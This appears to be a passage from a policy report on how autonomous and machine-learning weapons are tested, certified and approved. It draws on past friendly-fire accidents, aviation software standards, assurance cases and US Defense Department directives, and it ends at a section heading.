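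The Army also wrote new software and tested it in 2006 with a modified command post. According to Hawley, shootdowns of friendly aircraft, and conditions that could lead to them, were still "all-too-frequent during the test itself". He thought the test crews' poor training had also weakened the results. The request to release the software nevertheless left out most of the human problems. A decade later, Hawley wrote that similar errors still occurred in tests, particularly when events did not follow the script.

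### The USS *Vincennes*

On 3 July 1988, while fighting Iranian gunboats, the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus flying from Bandar Abbas to Dubai, and killed everyone on board. The ship carried Aegis, which combines a powerful radar with computers, displays and missiles. The Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) compared the ship's data tapes with what its operators remembered and reported.

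| | Recorded by the ship's computer | Reported by operators |
|---|---|---|
| IFF signal | Civilian type only | Military type, associated with Iranian F-14 fighters |
| Altitude shortly before launch | More than 12,000 feet, climbing | About 7,800 feet, descending |
| Speed | About 380 knots | About 445 knots |

The mistaken IFF signal probably came from the airport, which civilian and military aircraft shared. An operator selected the airliner on his screen as it took off. The symbol on the screen moved with the aircraft, but the area his equipment checked for IFF replies stayed near the runway for almost 90 seconds. During that time, a reply from a military aircraft on the ground could have reached the ship through unusual atmospheric conditions. The operator reported the airliner as an F-14.

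Why the crew believed the aircraft was descending remains disputed. Medical officers who advised the investigation suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which people who expect an attack unconsciously fit the evidence to it. *The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), by a Navy historian, gives another cause. In Cox's account, two ships had tracked the airliner under different numbers, and the computer kept one and reassigned the other to a distant US Navy jet. When the captain asked about the old number, he heard that the aircraft was descending at 450 knots. The 1988 investigation rejected a mix-up of tracks, but its own timeline lists a distant aircraft under the old number at 448 knots, which fits Cox's account without proving it.

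The captain learned of a possible threat about three minutes and 40 seconds before he decided to fire. One officer called out that the aircraft might be commercial, and the captain raised his hand to acknowledge him. The commander of the nearby frigate *Sides* concluded that the aircraft was no threat but, according to Cox, kept this to himself because he assumed the *Vincennes* had better information.

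The investigators called Aegis's performance excellent and thought the captain might have held fire if he had relied only on the computer's data. These findings only partly excuse the system, because the large screens in front of the captain could not show altitude, so he depended on others to read it out. The Navy had also designed its tools for telling friendly from hostile aircraft mainly for use in the open ocean, whereas the Persian Gulf had more than 1,000 commercial flights a week. Aegis could have passed verification by meeting its specification and still failed validation because it was poorly suited to this setting.

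The investigators recommended correcting both equipment defects. They also proposed that some target drones in missile exercises fly like airliners, close to simulated attackers. This would test whether a crew can decide not to fire, which a count of successful interceptions does not measure.

The Patriot crew trusted incorrect information from its computer, while the crew of the *Vincennes* overlooked correct information from its own. Testers therefore cannot assume that adding an operator makes a weapon safe without measuring how well the operator corrects the weapon's errors and whether the operator introduces new ones.

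### What the accidents imply for learned systems

Investigators of the Tornado's loss could read Patriot's criteria and see that they were too broad. If a trained network had made the mistake, they would have had the radar data and the network's output but no criteria to read, and would have had to replay the flight with small changes in speed, height and direction to find out what triggered the misclassification. The repair would also have been harder to check, because retraining might have changed how the network classified other aircraft.

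A classifier trained on thousands of recorded flights might have avoided the error by learning differences between a descending jet and a missile that a broad rule did not cover. However, the training data would have needed to include friendly aircraft that flew towards a battery without answering IFF, as well as interference that looks like a missile. Developers may not have had these examples before the war.

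Patriot entered service in 1984, so the Army also had nearly two decades to find its weaknesses through tests, exercises and an earlier war, in 1991, which produced anecdotal reports of near misses. A frequently retrained weapon would have no comparable record for its current version. But the Army knew about Patriot's misclassifications and failed to act on them in time. That organisational failure could happen with any kind of software.

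### Reports of recent use

Evidence about newer weapons is thinner, and reports often don't make clear what the software decided. In Ukraine, some attack drones use AI-assisted terminal guidance, in which software steers the drone over the last stretch of its flight, which helps when jamming cuts the link to the pilot. If the pilot has already marked the target, the software only follows it, so a hit is evidence of good tracking but does not show that the drone could have found a lawful target by itself. Accounts come largely from armed forces and manufacturers, who have an interest in publicising success.

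The best-known claim of an autonomous attack comes from Libya. A 2021 report by a UN panel of experts named the Kargu-2, a small Turkish drone, among weapons used against retreating fighters there, and described such weapons as able to attack without a link to an operator. Whether a Kargu-2 did so in Libya is disputed. The report does not establish that one did, because a drone with an autonomous mode can also attack under an operator's control, and the wreckage may look the same.

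Journalists reported accidents in US Navy tests of drone boats in 2025. The accidents involved no attack, so they are evidence about navigation and control but not about target selection.

The US cruiser *Gettysburg* shot down a Navy F/A-18 during operations around the Red Sea in December 2024. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* attributes the shootdown and a near miss to many problems, some of them systemic, and discusses the strain on the teams who run ships' combat centres. The shootdown has not been shown to be an autonomous attack either, but it suggests that crews still struggle to tell friend from foe 36 years after the *Vincennes* incident.

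### The missing denominator

An accident can prove that a failure is possible, but calculating how often it happens also requires the number of occasions on which it could have happened. For most weapons, nobody publishes that number. Some figures are available for Patriot, but its failure rate depends heavily on which occasions are counted.

US Patriot units fired in 11 engagements, two of them against friendly aircraft, which gives the 18 per cent that Hawley reports. With so few engagements, the data are compatible with an underlying rate from about 2 to 52 per cent. The figure also depends on how many missiles the enemy fires. If Iraq had fired ninety missiles instead of nine and Patriot had made the same two mistakes, the share would have been about 2 per cent, even though the system was no better.

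Two shootdowns in 41,000 coalition flights is a rate of one in 20,500. The Defense Science Board pointed out that some 60 fire units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so the rate per observation may have been below one in a million. A pilot would want to know the risk per flight within range of a battery, but the Board's 41,000 flights include some that never came near one.

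Ordinary testing would probably not have revealed the danger, partly because shootdowns were so rare per flight. At one shootdown in 20,500 flights, a test of 299 randomly chosen flights has a 98.5 per cent chance of ending without one. Testers would need about 61,000 flights for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one. They could have improved their chances by simulating aircraft with broken IFF, but that would not have told them how often shootdowns would happen in war.

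Drone users' choice of which videos to publish distorts the picture further. Suppose a drone hits its target in 30 of 100 attacks, and its users release videos of half the hits and 1 per cent of the misses. The public would see about 21 hits for every miss and might conclude that the drone succeeds about 96 per cent of the time. Combat data from Ukraine could correct this only if those who share the data include the misses.

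Some accidents are also more likely to be discovered than others. An air force notices when one of its own aircraft fails to return, and an ally that loses one will demand an inquiry. But when a farmer's truck is wrongly attacked behind enemy lines, there may be no witness whom the attacker can or will interview. The known cases therefore probably overstate friendly losses relative to civilian ones.

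A useful record would have to include every activation, every target the weapon rejected, and every operator intervention. Without such a record, investigators can still add each known failure to the tests that every later version must pass. Patriot's developers could do this for a descending jet with a dead transponder, but they could not learn from the accident how many other combinations of conditions might cause a failure.

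## Certification schemes proposed by engineers

Tests and accident records do not cover many combinations of conditions, so civil aviation regulators look at how engineers built flight software as well as how it performed. Engineers have proposed ways to extend this approach to machine learning and to weapons.

### How regulators certify aircraft software

Engineers start by judging how much harm a failure could do. Under DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, they assign each program a level from A to E. Level A is for software whose failure could cause the loss of the aircraft. Level C is for less serious failures, such as one that significantly increases the crew's workload, and level E is for failures with no effect on safety. The closer a program is to level A, the more evidence its developers need.

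Suppose a munition had to meet these rules. One requirement might be that the warhead stays locked unless the munition is inside its permitted area, someone has armed it and nobody has cancelled the attack. Engineers break such requirements down until a programmer can turn each one into a few lines of code, in this case

permit = inside AND armed AND NOT cancelled

Developers also record which requirement each line of code serves and which tests check it, so that a reviewer can find out why any line is there. Engineers call this traceability. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* explains that developers must show by testing that the software satisfies each documented requirement. They also examine how it behaves with failed equipment, invalid inputs and degraded sensor data.

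Testers then measure coverage, the share of the code their tests have run. At level C, the tests must run every statement. At level B, they must also make every decision come out both true and false, and at level A they must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Four tests are enough for the warhead lock: one in which all three conditions allow the attack, and one for each condition failing alone. If tests written from the requirements never run some line, engineers have to find out whether a test is missing or the line serves no requirement.

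For the most critical software, someone other than the author must check much of this work. An authority independent of the manufacturer then reviews the evidence and decides whether to approve the aircraft. This authority is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in the European Union.

A trained network breaks the chain between the detailed requirements and the code. SAE International and EUROCAE, an American and a European standards body, have a joint committee on machine learning. Its slides for an FAA meeting, *Development and Assurance guidelines for Aeronautical Systems and Equipment* (2025), place the problem in the low-level design, which the machine develops and which engineers cannot trace directly to functional needs. Engineers can still write "recognise this type of radar at two kilometres" and test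 for it, but they cannot identify which weights carry out this requirement or which requirement a given weight serves.

Code coverage also loses most of its value for neural networks. The code that runs a simple network is a short loop, and processing a single image will normally run every statement and take both branches of the decision that sets negative totals to zero, since some totals are negative and others are positive. Testers could therefore report full coverage after one image and know almost nothing about how the network treats any other.

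### Learning assurance

In its concept paper of March 2024, EASA proposes examining the data and the training instead of the weights, an approach it calls learning assurance. This means taking planned and systematic actions to show, with adequate confidence, that developers have found and corrected the errors in a learning process. The trained component must then meet its requirements, perform well enough on new data and cope with disturbances. Developers must also define the conditions in which the component will operate, much like a weapon's operating envelope, and show that their data represent those conditions.

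For a munition that searches for and attacks radars, an examiner might ask how many training images show the desert at dusk, who labelled them, and whether the test images came from different flights. If the developer took the training and test images from the same ten flights, a high test score might only show that the model had memorised features of those flights.

This is a less complete check than traceability. EASA accepts that engineers may not always be able to open the "AI black box", and it has separate objectives for reducing the risk that remains. It also warns that current technology may not meet some of its objectives. Werner (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, adds that EASA does not specify tools and processes for meeting the objectives, so developers have to work these out themselves.

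Both schemes limit the damage that a trained component could do. The first issue of the SAE and EUROCAE standard, known as ARP6983 or ED-324, would cover aircraft software only up to level C. EASA likewise said in 2024 that it would at first accept no machine-learning components at levels A or B. A recognition network whose mistake could by itself kill civilians would presumably belong at level A or B, so neither scheme would currently accept it. This is only an analogy, because the levels were written for dangers to aircraft and EASA has no authority over military aircraft, but the limits show how cautious civil aviation engineers still are.

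Designers can partly avoid the limit by giving the critical task to another component. NASA (2024) outlined how a safety argument for a system with a trained component could rely on the system's architecture, so that only certain components matter at the stricter levels. In a munition, this could work for enforcing the permitted area, which a run-time monitor can do, but not for recognizing targets.

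The draft from SAE International and EUROCAE covers only supervised learning, which means learning from labelled examples, and requires developers to finish it before the system enters service. The two bodies treat a deployed model as ordinary software that is either correct and qualified or not. The FAA's guiding principles also distinguish "learned AI" from "learning AI". Reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error with rewards, does not have to continue in use. Developers can train a model this way and then freeze it, as they did with the agents in the AlphaDogfight final.

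Most of these rules are still drafts. The committee began work in 2019, received about 1,800 comments in a first ballot and hoped to publish its standard in June 2026. EUROCAE's web page for the working group, *WG-114*, still listed the standard as a draft in late October, with publication due on 31 December. A report on reinforcement learning should follow in June 2027.

EASA's first regulatory proposal, published in November 2025, covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them, as Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation* reports. Comments closed in March 2026, and AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September that EASA had not yet responded to them. A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation. In June, EASA (2026) released a draft of its next concept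 paper, which adds reinforcement learning and advanced automation, where the human user may not be present. Until the rules are final, EASA works case by case. It says certification projects already apply its first two concept papers through special conditions, which are requirements written for a particular product.

### An assurance case for a permitted area

A developer who cannot follow a settled standard can present an assurance case, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a defined use. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), of the consultancy Adelard, wrote templates for assurance cases for Dstl, the British defence ministry's research laboratory. A case consists of claims about the system, evidence, and arguments that connect the two. A claim such as "the system is adequately safe" is too vague to test, so engineers make it more precise and divide it into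 sub-claims until evidence can support each one directly.

For the loitering munition in the desert, a precise version of the claim "the system will not engage outside its area" might be that the chance of the warhead detonating outside the rectangle the commander approved is below 1 in 100 per flight. The table divides this claim into five sub-claims, with invented test results.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Failure rate that the evidence rules out |
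|---|---|---|
| The munition holds the rectangle that the commander approved | 2,995 rehearsed loadings without an error | 1 in 1,000 |
| It knows its position to within 20 metres | 59 flights under jamming without a larger error | 1 in 20 |
| The monitor refuses any attack too close to the boundary | Mathematical proof | Any failure, if the assumptions hold |
| The warhead stays locked when the monitor refuses | 2,995 bench trials without a failure | 1 in 1,000 |
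| The munition hits close enough to the predicted point | 598 practice dives without a larger miss | 1 in 200 |

If these are the only ways for the claim to fail, the chance of failure is at most the sum of the separate chances:

0.001 + 0.05 + 0 + 0.001 + 0.005 = 0.057, or 5.7 per cent.

The evidence therefore does not support a limit of 1 in 100. The position estimate contributes 5 of the 5.7 percentage points, so more bench trials of the lock would make almost no difference. To meet the limit, the testers would need 998 clean flights under jamming instead of 59. Each of the four test results has 95 per cent confidence, but the confidence that all four limits hold could be as low as 80 per cent.

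Bloomfield and colleagues require a "side claim" to justify each such step. Here, the side claim would be that the five sub-claims cover every way of failing. This is false, because a damaged munition could crash outside the area and explode even though its lock had worked correctly. The developer therefore needs a sixth sub-claim about crashes.

The method also asks engineers to look for "defeaters", which are reasons to doubt a claim. A test flight that strayed by 500 metres would be direct evidence against the claim about position. Other, subtler defeaters don't dispute the test results but weaken the conclusions drawn from them. For example, the 59 flights covered only the jamming that the testers produced, whereas an enemy might send false satellite signals that shift the estimated position a little at a time. More flights against the same jammers would not remove this doubt. The same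 doubt also undermines the proof, because the monitor relies on the same position estimate.

The position estimate is therefore the weakest point. The developer could add a camera that estimates the position separately by matching the ground to a map, and forbid attacks when the two estimates disagree. The developer would then need evidence that the camera check works, and it may work poorly over featureless desert.

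Such a case helps an assessor see where the evidence is thin, but its quality depends on who looks for the doubts, and a manufacturer has little reason to search hard. Bloomfield and colleagues list personal bias as a source of doubt and suggest writing a counter-case that tries to refute the claim. They call calculating overall confidence "very much a research topic". The claim "the system will not attack civilians" would be much harder to support, because most of its evidence would have to come from tests of the recognition network. For trained components, Bloomfield and colleagues found many possible performance measures that engineers cannot easily compare.

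### Certification in place of control over each attack

An assurance case can show that a weapon stays inside its assigned area, but somebody may have assigned the wrong area. Mary Cummings, a robotics professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, based a proposal partly on such an error. In *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Technology and Society, 2019), she argues that states should demand "meaningful human certification" of weapons instead of meaningful human control, a term she considers ill-defined. She says that people under time pressure overlook information and that even an attentive person needs about half a second to react.

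Cummings illustrates this with two engagements. In the first, in May 1999, the US Air Force mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, killing three journalists and injuring more than 20 people. The intended target was a supply warehouse about 500 yards away. The Central Intelligence Agency had provided the wrong coordinates, partly because of faulty maps, and the review process failed to catch the error. Cummings considers this a low-uncertainty engagement because the planned target was known and could not move.

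The other engagement involved much more uncertainty. On 14 April 1994, US F-15 fighters enforcing a no-fly zone over northern Iraq shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters, killing all 26 people on board. The pilots had mistaken them for Iraqi Hind helicopters. A controller on a radar aircraft had cleared the Black Hawks to enter the zone, but a colleague on the same aircraft, who was talking to the fighters, did not know this. One investigation found 130 human errors.

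Cummings proposes certification at two layers. At the strategic layer, a senior decision-maker certifies that a target is legitimate and sets the conditions for attacking it. At the design layer, the manufacturer and the armed forces must show that the weapon can find and attack that target correctly. If targets move or appear unexpectedly, the weapon must be shown to be "significantly better than humans in similar circumstances" at identifying targets and at responding to events within the rules of engagement. It must also have safeguards against hacking. She would end American weapons manufacturers' legal protection from liability for battlefield accidents.

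In her view, the Tomahawk cruise missile already meets the standard for fixed, well-mapped targets. It compares the ground below with stored images and uses no machine learning. If a weapon also met the standard for moving targets, she thinks armed forces would be obliged to use it. But she concedes that only a small percentage of targets are fixed and well mapped. She also concedes that vision systems based on machine learning did not meet her standard and would not soon, and that engineers did not know how to test them for errors. Vision models have improved since 2019, but aviation's standards bodies still exclude them from the most critical functions.

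Her examples support the proposal less than they first seem to. A perfectly certified bomb would also have hit the embassy, because the error came before the weapon was involved. She accepts that mistakes happen at the strategic layer, but replies that it is at least clear who is accountable for them. The Black Hawk case is good evidence that human control can fail, because the pilots did have control. But it does not show that a machine would have done better, since a weapon without the information about the clearance might also have fired.

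This exposes a difficulty with "similar circumstances". If the weapon receives data from the radar aircraft's computer and the pilots get only what a controller tells them over the radio, the weapon may outperform them because of its data link. A fair test would give both the same information. But armed forces would also want to know whether giving pilots the better link would save more lives than replacing them.

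"Significantly better" also needs a numerical margin. Distinguishing a weapon's 4 per cent error rate from the soldiers' 5 per cent took about 2,500 trials in the earlier example, but if the weapon's rate is 1 per cent, about 120 are usually enough. Requiring a large margin therefore reduces the number of trials needed, though fewer weapons will pass.

A weapon can also outperform people on average and still be more dangerous in some situations. Unlike pilots, who make different mistakes from one another, copies of a frozen model all respond to the same image in the same way. An enemy who finds one image that causes an error can use it against every copy. Testers would have to compare the weapon with people separately for each important set of conditions, including deliberate deception, which multiplies the number of trials.

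Some opponents hold on moral grounds that a person should decide on each killing, even if tests showed that a machine would make fewer mistakes. Others can accept Cummings's test but reject her choice between certification and human control, because a state could require both. The diplomats' 2025 draft combines testing with limits on targets, time and area. That combination seems sensible as long as engineers cannot predict how a recognition network will fail.

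### Approval in stages

If no one can test a weapon for every use at once, an authority can approve a few uses and add others later. Aviation is moving in this direction. EASA notes that most manufacturers plan to start with systems that assist people and give machines more authority later, and the FAA's principles include an incremental approach. For trained systems that change, Bloomfield and colleagues suggest limited deployment and a staged roll-out, in which a few units receive the new version before the rest.

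Approval of the munition that hunts radars might start with an aircraft carrying the seeker over the desert, with no weapon attached, to record what the seeker would have attacked. The army could then launch the munition at one type of radar in an empty area, with a person approving each attack. If the records were good enough, the authority would let the munition attack that type of radar on its own. The army would apply to add another type of radar or another kind of terrain only after that.

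Each extension still needs new trials, because a good record in the desert is weak evidence of how the munition will perform on farmland. Monitored use is mainly useful for checking how well the earlier tests predicted performance. If the tests ruled out a failure rate above 1 in 100 and the munition then fails 6 times in 200 uses, something was wrong with the tests, and the authority should be more sceptical of the farmland tests too.

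Before use begins, the authority should also set a rule for suspending approval. Suppose it investigates every wrongful attack and suspends approval after a second one within 200 uses. A weapon that attacks wrongly once in 1,000 uses on average would have a less than 2 per cent chance of losing its approval through bad luck in 200 uses. For one that does so once in 50 uses, the chance would be about 91 per cent. These figures assume that somebody discovers every wrongful attack, which is unlikely behind enemy lines.

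EASA (2026) suggests that aviation authorities ask applicants how they will detect worse performance, changes in the data, misuse and unexpected behaviour after deployment. If an army cannot answer this for a weapon, its first stage is just a smaller deployment without adequate monitoring. Even with good monitoring, staged deployment is harder to justify morally for weapons than for cars. A safety driver can usually correct a car's mistake before anyone is hurt, but once people stop approving attacks, they may learn of a weapon's mistake only after it has hurt someone. This is a strong reason to keep the stage with human approval long and to record the attacks that people refuse.

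### What counts as a material change

Staged approval applies to a particular version of the weapon, so the authority needs a rule for when an update requires a new certificate. Tracing the changed lines of code works for ordinary software but not for a retrained neural network.

The simplest rule would treat every retrained model as new. This is safe but expensive, and it delays updates. Bloomfield and colleagues point out that if someone has found a critical flaw, keeping the old version can be riskier than updating it.

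How much a network's weights have changed is a poor guide to how much its behaviour has changed. If two units swap places along with their connections, many weights change position but every output stays the same. A much smaller change can alter which targets a weapon attacks. If a munition attacks when its confidence score exceeds 0.8, adding 0.05 to a single constant at the output would make it attack every object that used to score between 0.75 and 0.8.

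Average accuracy can mislead as well. Suppose the old model classified 9,500 of 10,000 test images correctly and the new one classifies 9,600 correctly. The new model might have corrected 300 errors and introduced 200 others. If the corrected errors were missed radars and the new ones are farm trucks mistaken for targets, the update has made the weapon more dangerous to civilians.

A better method compares the decisions of the two versions. Whenever the new model attacks wrongly, either the old model would have done the same or only the new one attacks. Therefore

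P(new model attacks wrongly) ≤ P(old model attacks wrongly) + P(only the new model attacks, and wrongly).

The old certificate already limits the first term on the right. To estimate the second, testers can run both models on a large set of recorded scenes and examine by hand only those in which the new model attacks and the old one does not.

Suppose the old model's certificate is based on 2,995 trials without an error, which support an error rate below 1 in 1,000. Developers then retrain the model to recognise a new enemy vehicle. On 30,000 fresh scenes, chosen to represent expected use, the new model attacks in 120 where the old one did not. People examine these 120 and find the new enemy vehicle in 118 and a civilian truck in two. At 95 per cent confidence, two errors in 30,000 scenes are compatible with a rate of up to about 1 in 4,800. Adding this to the old limit gives about 1.2 in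 1,000. This evidence no longer supports a rate below 1 in 1,000, so the change is material and the model needs new trials.

Using this calculation, an authority could treat a change as material if the evidence no longer showed that wrongful attacks stay below the certified rate throughout the approved envelope. Changes outside the network can also be material under this rule.

| Change | Material? | What to repeat |
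|---|---|---|
| Retraining for a new target type | Yes, because the weapon will attack new things | Recognition tests for old and new targets and for civilian objects |
| Retraining on the same data with a different random start | Unknown until testers compare decisions | The comparison, then full tests if the certified rate is in doubt |
| Lowering the confidence needed for an attack | Yes, although no weight has changed | Tests of wrongful attacks |
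| Moving the same model to a new processor | Only if rounding or timing changes decisions | The comparison on the new hardware |
| A new enemy decoy, with no change to the weapon | Yes, if the decoy is likely in the approved area | Trials with the decoy, or a narrower envelope |

The proof that a separate monitor keeps the munition inside its area still holds after all of these changes, as long as the monitor, its sensors and the flight characteristics stay the same.

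Small updates can together push a weapon's error rate past its limit. If each of 20 updates raises the rate of wrongful attacks by 1 in 10,000, each increase looks small against a limit of 1 in 1,000, but together they add 2 in 1,000. Testers should therefore compare each update with the last version that passed full tests, not with the version just before it. They also need test scenes that the developers have not seen.

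A weapon that learns in use may change too often for these schemes to work. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest monitoring such a weapon continuously and setting limits in advance on how far its parameters may change. Limits can work for a setting like a camera's brightness correction, because testers can try values across the whole permitted range. They are much less promising for the millions of weights in a recognition network, because nobody knows which combinations of values are safe.

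## Military approval procedures and audits of them

Armed forces approve their own weapons, without an outside regulator like those in civil aviation. The United States publishes its procedure for autonomous weapons in the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced the first version, from 2012. Two Pentagon documents on testing, from 2024 and 2025, add detail for systems that use machine learning. The White House ordered a rewrite of the directive in June 2026, so parts of the procedure may change.

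### Which weapons need senior approval

Suppose a US service wants to buy the loitering munition that hunts radars in the desert. Officials have to decide whether the munition needs approval from senior Pentagon leaders, which depends on how the service intends to use it.

If an operator sends the munition to search an area for any radar of a listed type, it counts as an autonomous weapon, because the operator has chosen only a class of target. Under the directive, even a class as narrow as one model of tank is not a "specific target group". The same munition, even with identical software, counts as semi-autonomous and needs no senior approval if the operator selects one radar and plans the launch so that only this radar should be in view when the seeker switches on.

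| Weapon and intended use | Senior approval? |
|---|---|
| Munition that searches an area for any radar of a listed type | Yes |
| The same munition, bought only for use against radars that an operator has selected | No |
| Supervised missile battery that protects a staffed base or a crewed ship against sudden or massed attack | No |
| Supervised weapon that protects a drone boat on operations | No |
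| Jammer that selects enemy equipment by itself but does no physical damage | No |

"Supervised" means an operator can stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. The defensive weapons in the table must also target equipment, not people.

The exemption for defensive weapons would probably cover Aegis and Patriot, the systems involved in the shootdowns of 1988 and 2003. A Patriot battery in automatic mode can protect a staffed base, its crew can stop a launch, and its intended targets are incoming missiles and aircraft. An incoming missile may leave a crew too little time to approve each shot, which is a good reason to allow such weapons but a much weaker reason to skip a review that would take place long before any attack. Exempt weapons still need approval under the ordinary purchasing rules and must go through the same kinds of testing as other autonomous and semi-autonomous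 weapons.

The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons depends on how the service intends to use them, and intentions can change in wartime. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, an analysis of the pending rewrite, warns that some weapons can already operate fully autonomously and count as semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy. The directive forbids commanders from using such a weapon autonomously without specific approval. But if a commander under pressure did so anyway, the munition would search a whole district after being tested with only one radar in view.

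### Approval before development and before fielding

A munition that does need senior approval needs it twice, before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff decide both times, joined by the under secretary for research and engineering before development and by the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment before fielding.

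Before development, reviewers examine the design and the plans. If the munition cannot complete an attack within the time and area that the commander intended, it must break off or request an operator's input. The design and the planned way of using it must account for the risk to people and objects that are not targets. The service must also present a test plan and a preliminary legal review.

The directive sets no maximum failure rate. Testing must meet a "sufficient standard" that reflects how much harm an unintended attack could do, and the under secretary for research and engineering oversees work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability. One set of officials could therefore accept 299 trials of the munition without a wrongful attack, which supports a failure rate below 1 in 100, while another could require 2,995. Officials must also judge what counts as minimising failures, which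 the directive defines as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still carrying out the mission.

The 2012 version of the directive stated that testing and training "will ensure" that weapons function as anticipated. The 2023 version requires only that testing and training "provide sufficient confidence" of this. Paul Scharre, who annotated the new text for CNAS (2023), called this a softer requirement. It is also more realistic, because no finite number of trials can ensure how a weapon will behave. However, its strictness depends on the people who decide how much confidence is sufficient.

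Both versions of the directive require confidence that the weapon will work against adaptive adversaries, and the 2023 text adds that these adversaries take "realistic and practicable countermeasures". Testers need not assume an enemy with unlimited resources, but for the munition the addition excludes very little, because an enemy needs few resources to switch off a transmitter, set out a decoy or park a radar next to a village. The team playing an adaptive enemy would need to see how the munition reacted and change tactics in response, over several rounds. The directive does not specify how many rounds the team gets or how much it may know about the munition, although both could easily decide the result.

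Before fielding, the officials check that operators have adequate training, that the controls are easy to understand, that lawyers have completed their review, and that someone will monitor the weapon in use. They also check that testers have assessed its performance under realistic conditions, including enemy action. Read literally, this requires an assessment but sets no pass mark. The general requirement of sufficient confidence still applies, so the officials would have grounds to reject a weapon that performed badly. They could also accept it, as the Air Force did with the Predator drone after it failed its operational tests. The Pentagon's director of operational testing, who evaluates the results for major programmes, has a representative in the working group that supports the reviews but no vote on approval.

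If there is an urgent military need, any of the four senior officials can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive both reviews. The duties to test the weapon and to review its legality appear elsewhere in the directive, so on a plain reading they still apply after a waiver. However, the waiver clause sets no time limit and does not require a missed review to be held later.

### What the Pentagon tells its testers

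The details of testing are in separate documents, such as the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), which advises government teams that test systems during development. The guidebook states that traditional comprehensive testing is "no longer feasible" for many AI components because they have very many parameters, their outputs are hard to predict, and small changes in input can alter those outputs sharply.

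The guidebook explains why a standard testing shortcut fails for trained networks. Testers of physical systems measure performance at selected points and estimate what happens in between. This works for aircraft because their behaviour usually changes smoothly, and engineers know where it does not, for example near the speed of sound. Engineers do not know where a trained network's behaviour will change abruptly. Suppose a munition wrongly attacks trucks in 1 per cent of trials at one kilometre and in 3 per cent at three kilometres. Testers who draw a straight line between the two results would expect 2 per cent at two kilometres. The true figure could be 40 per cent, perhaps because a truck at that distance takes up as many pixels as the radars in the training images did. Such failures can occur anywhere in the approved conditions, not only at their edges.

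The guidebook therefore recommends testing average and worst-case performance separately. Planned samples may be enough to measure the average. For the worst case, testers should search for failures by using each result to choose the next trial, because even covering arrays, the tables of runs that include every pair of settings, may miss the dangerous combinations. The automated tools for this search all require an approved simulator, which would be hard to validate for target recognition among civilians. The diplomats' standard of "all likely or intended use scenarios" is more than the Pentagon's own test specialists think they can deliver for such components.

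Once development is far enough along, the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) governs operational testing, which examines the complete system in realistic use. Much of the manual concerns who may see the test data. The munition's developers would have training images, validation images for adjusting the model, and test images that they share with the official testers. The testers must also keep an independent set that the developers never see, covering both familiar and new conditions.

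An independent set can show why a model does worse in official tests than in the developer's. Suppose the network is right on 97 per cent of the shared test images but only 85 per cent of the independent ones. If it scores 96 per cent on the half of the independent set that shows familiar desert and 74 per cent on the half with new conditions, such as snow or a new kind of decoy, the cause is probably distribution shift rather than tuning to the shared images. If it scores 85 per cent on both halves, tuning is the more likely explanation. The weakness of the rule is that the independent set may be partly or wholly synthetic, so it could share the errors of the simulator that produced it.

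The manual also requires testers to examine people and machine together, to find out whether users can predict what the system will do and whether they can recognise and react to unexpected behaviour in time. The Army had never tested whether Patriot crews could catch the computer's mistakes. Testers following the manual would have had to show a crew a friendly aircraft that the computer had misclassified and observe how the crew responded.

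However, the manual does not apply to reinforcement learning, generative AI or "other advanced types of AI". It focuses on supervised learning, where testing procedures are most mature, and the Pentagon intends to extend it later. Reinforcement learning produced the agents that won the AlphaDogfight final, and the guidebook lists automated defensive weapons among the technique's uses. If a weapon chose its tactics through reinforcement learning, the directive would still require rigorous testing, but the manual would contain no procedure for it. The guidebook also leaves much of the subject, and the problems specific to autonomy, to later publications.

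### Retesting after a change

After initial operational tests, any change to the munition must undergo "appropriate" testing to make sure that it has not weakened critical safety features. The directive is more specific about changes to operating states, such as transit, search, attack and return. Each new or revised state needs extra tests, and changing the permitted transitions between states may require new tests of the whole system.

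Those triggers suit software that engineers write by hand. Retraining the recognition network can change which objects cause the munition to pass from search to attack without adding a state or changing the transition between states. Testers would have to rely on the general duty to carry out appropriate testing, and decide for themselves whether telling a farm truck from a radar vehicle is a critical safety feature, which it plainly should be.

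A modified weapon also needs new senior reviews if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures differ substantially from what the officials approved. Because the comparison is with the approved version rather than the latest one, small updates should trigger a review once they add up to a substantial change. This works only if someone tracks the accumulated changes, and the working group advises on whether a review is necessary only when a service asks it to.

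The rule on modified weapons does not apply if the enemy introduces a new decoy but the munition stays the same. In that case, the service has to monitor changes in the operating environment and decide whether they call for more testing. The manual also requires the programme's manager to set the criteria for retesting in advance, and testers to make it possible to detect drift in the data promptly. Testers should also support ways to return to an earlier version if the new one behaves badly.

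The directive requires testers to confirm that the service can quickly reprogram the weapon on new data to correct unintended behaviour. This is in tension with its retesting requirement, because the longer testers spend retesting a retrained network, the longer a weapon with a known fault stays in use.

Unlike the aviation industry's draft standard, the guidebook allows for systems that keep learning in operation. It advises testers to repeat average-case and worst-case tests as such a system changes.

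### The legal review

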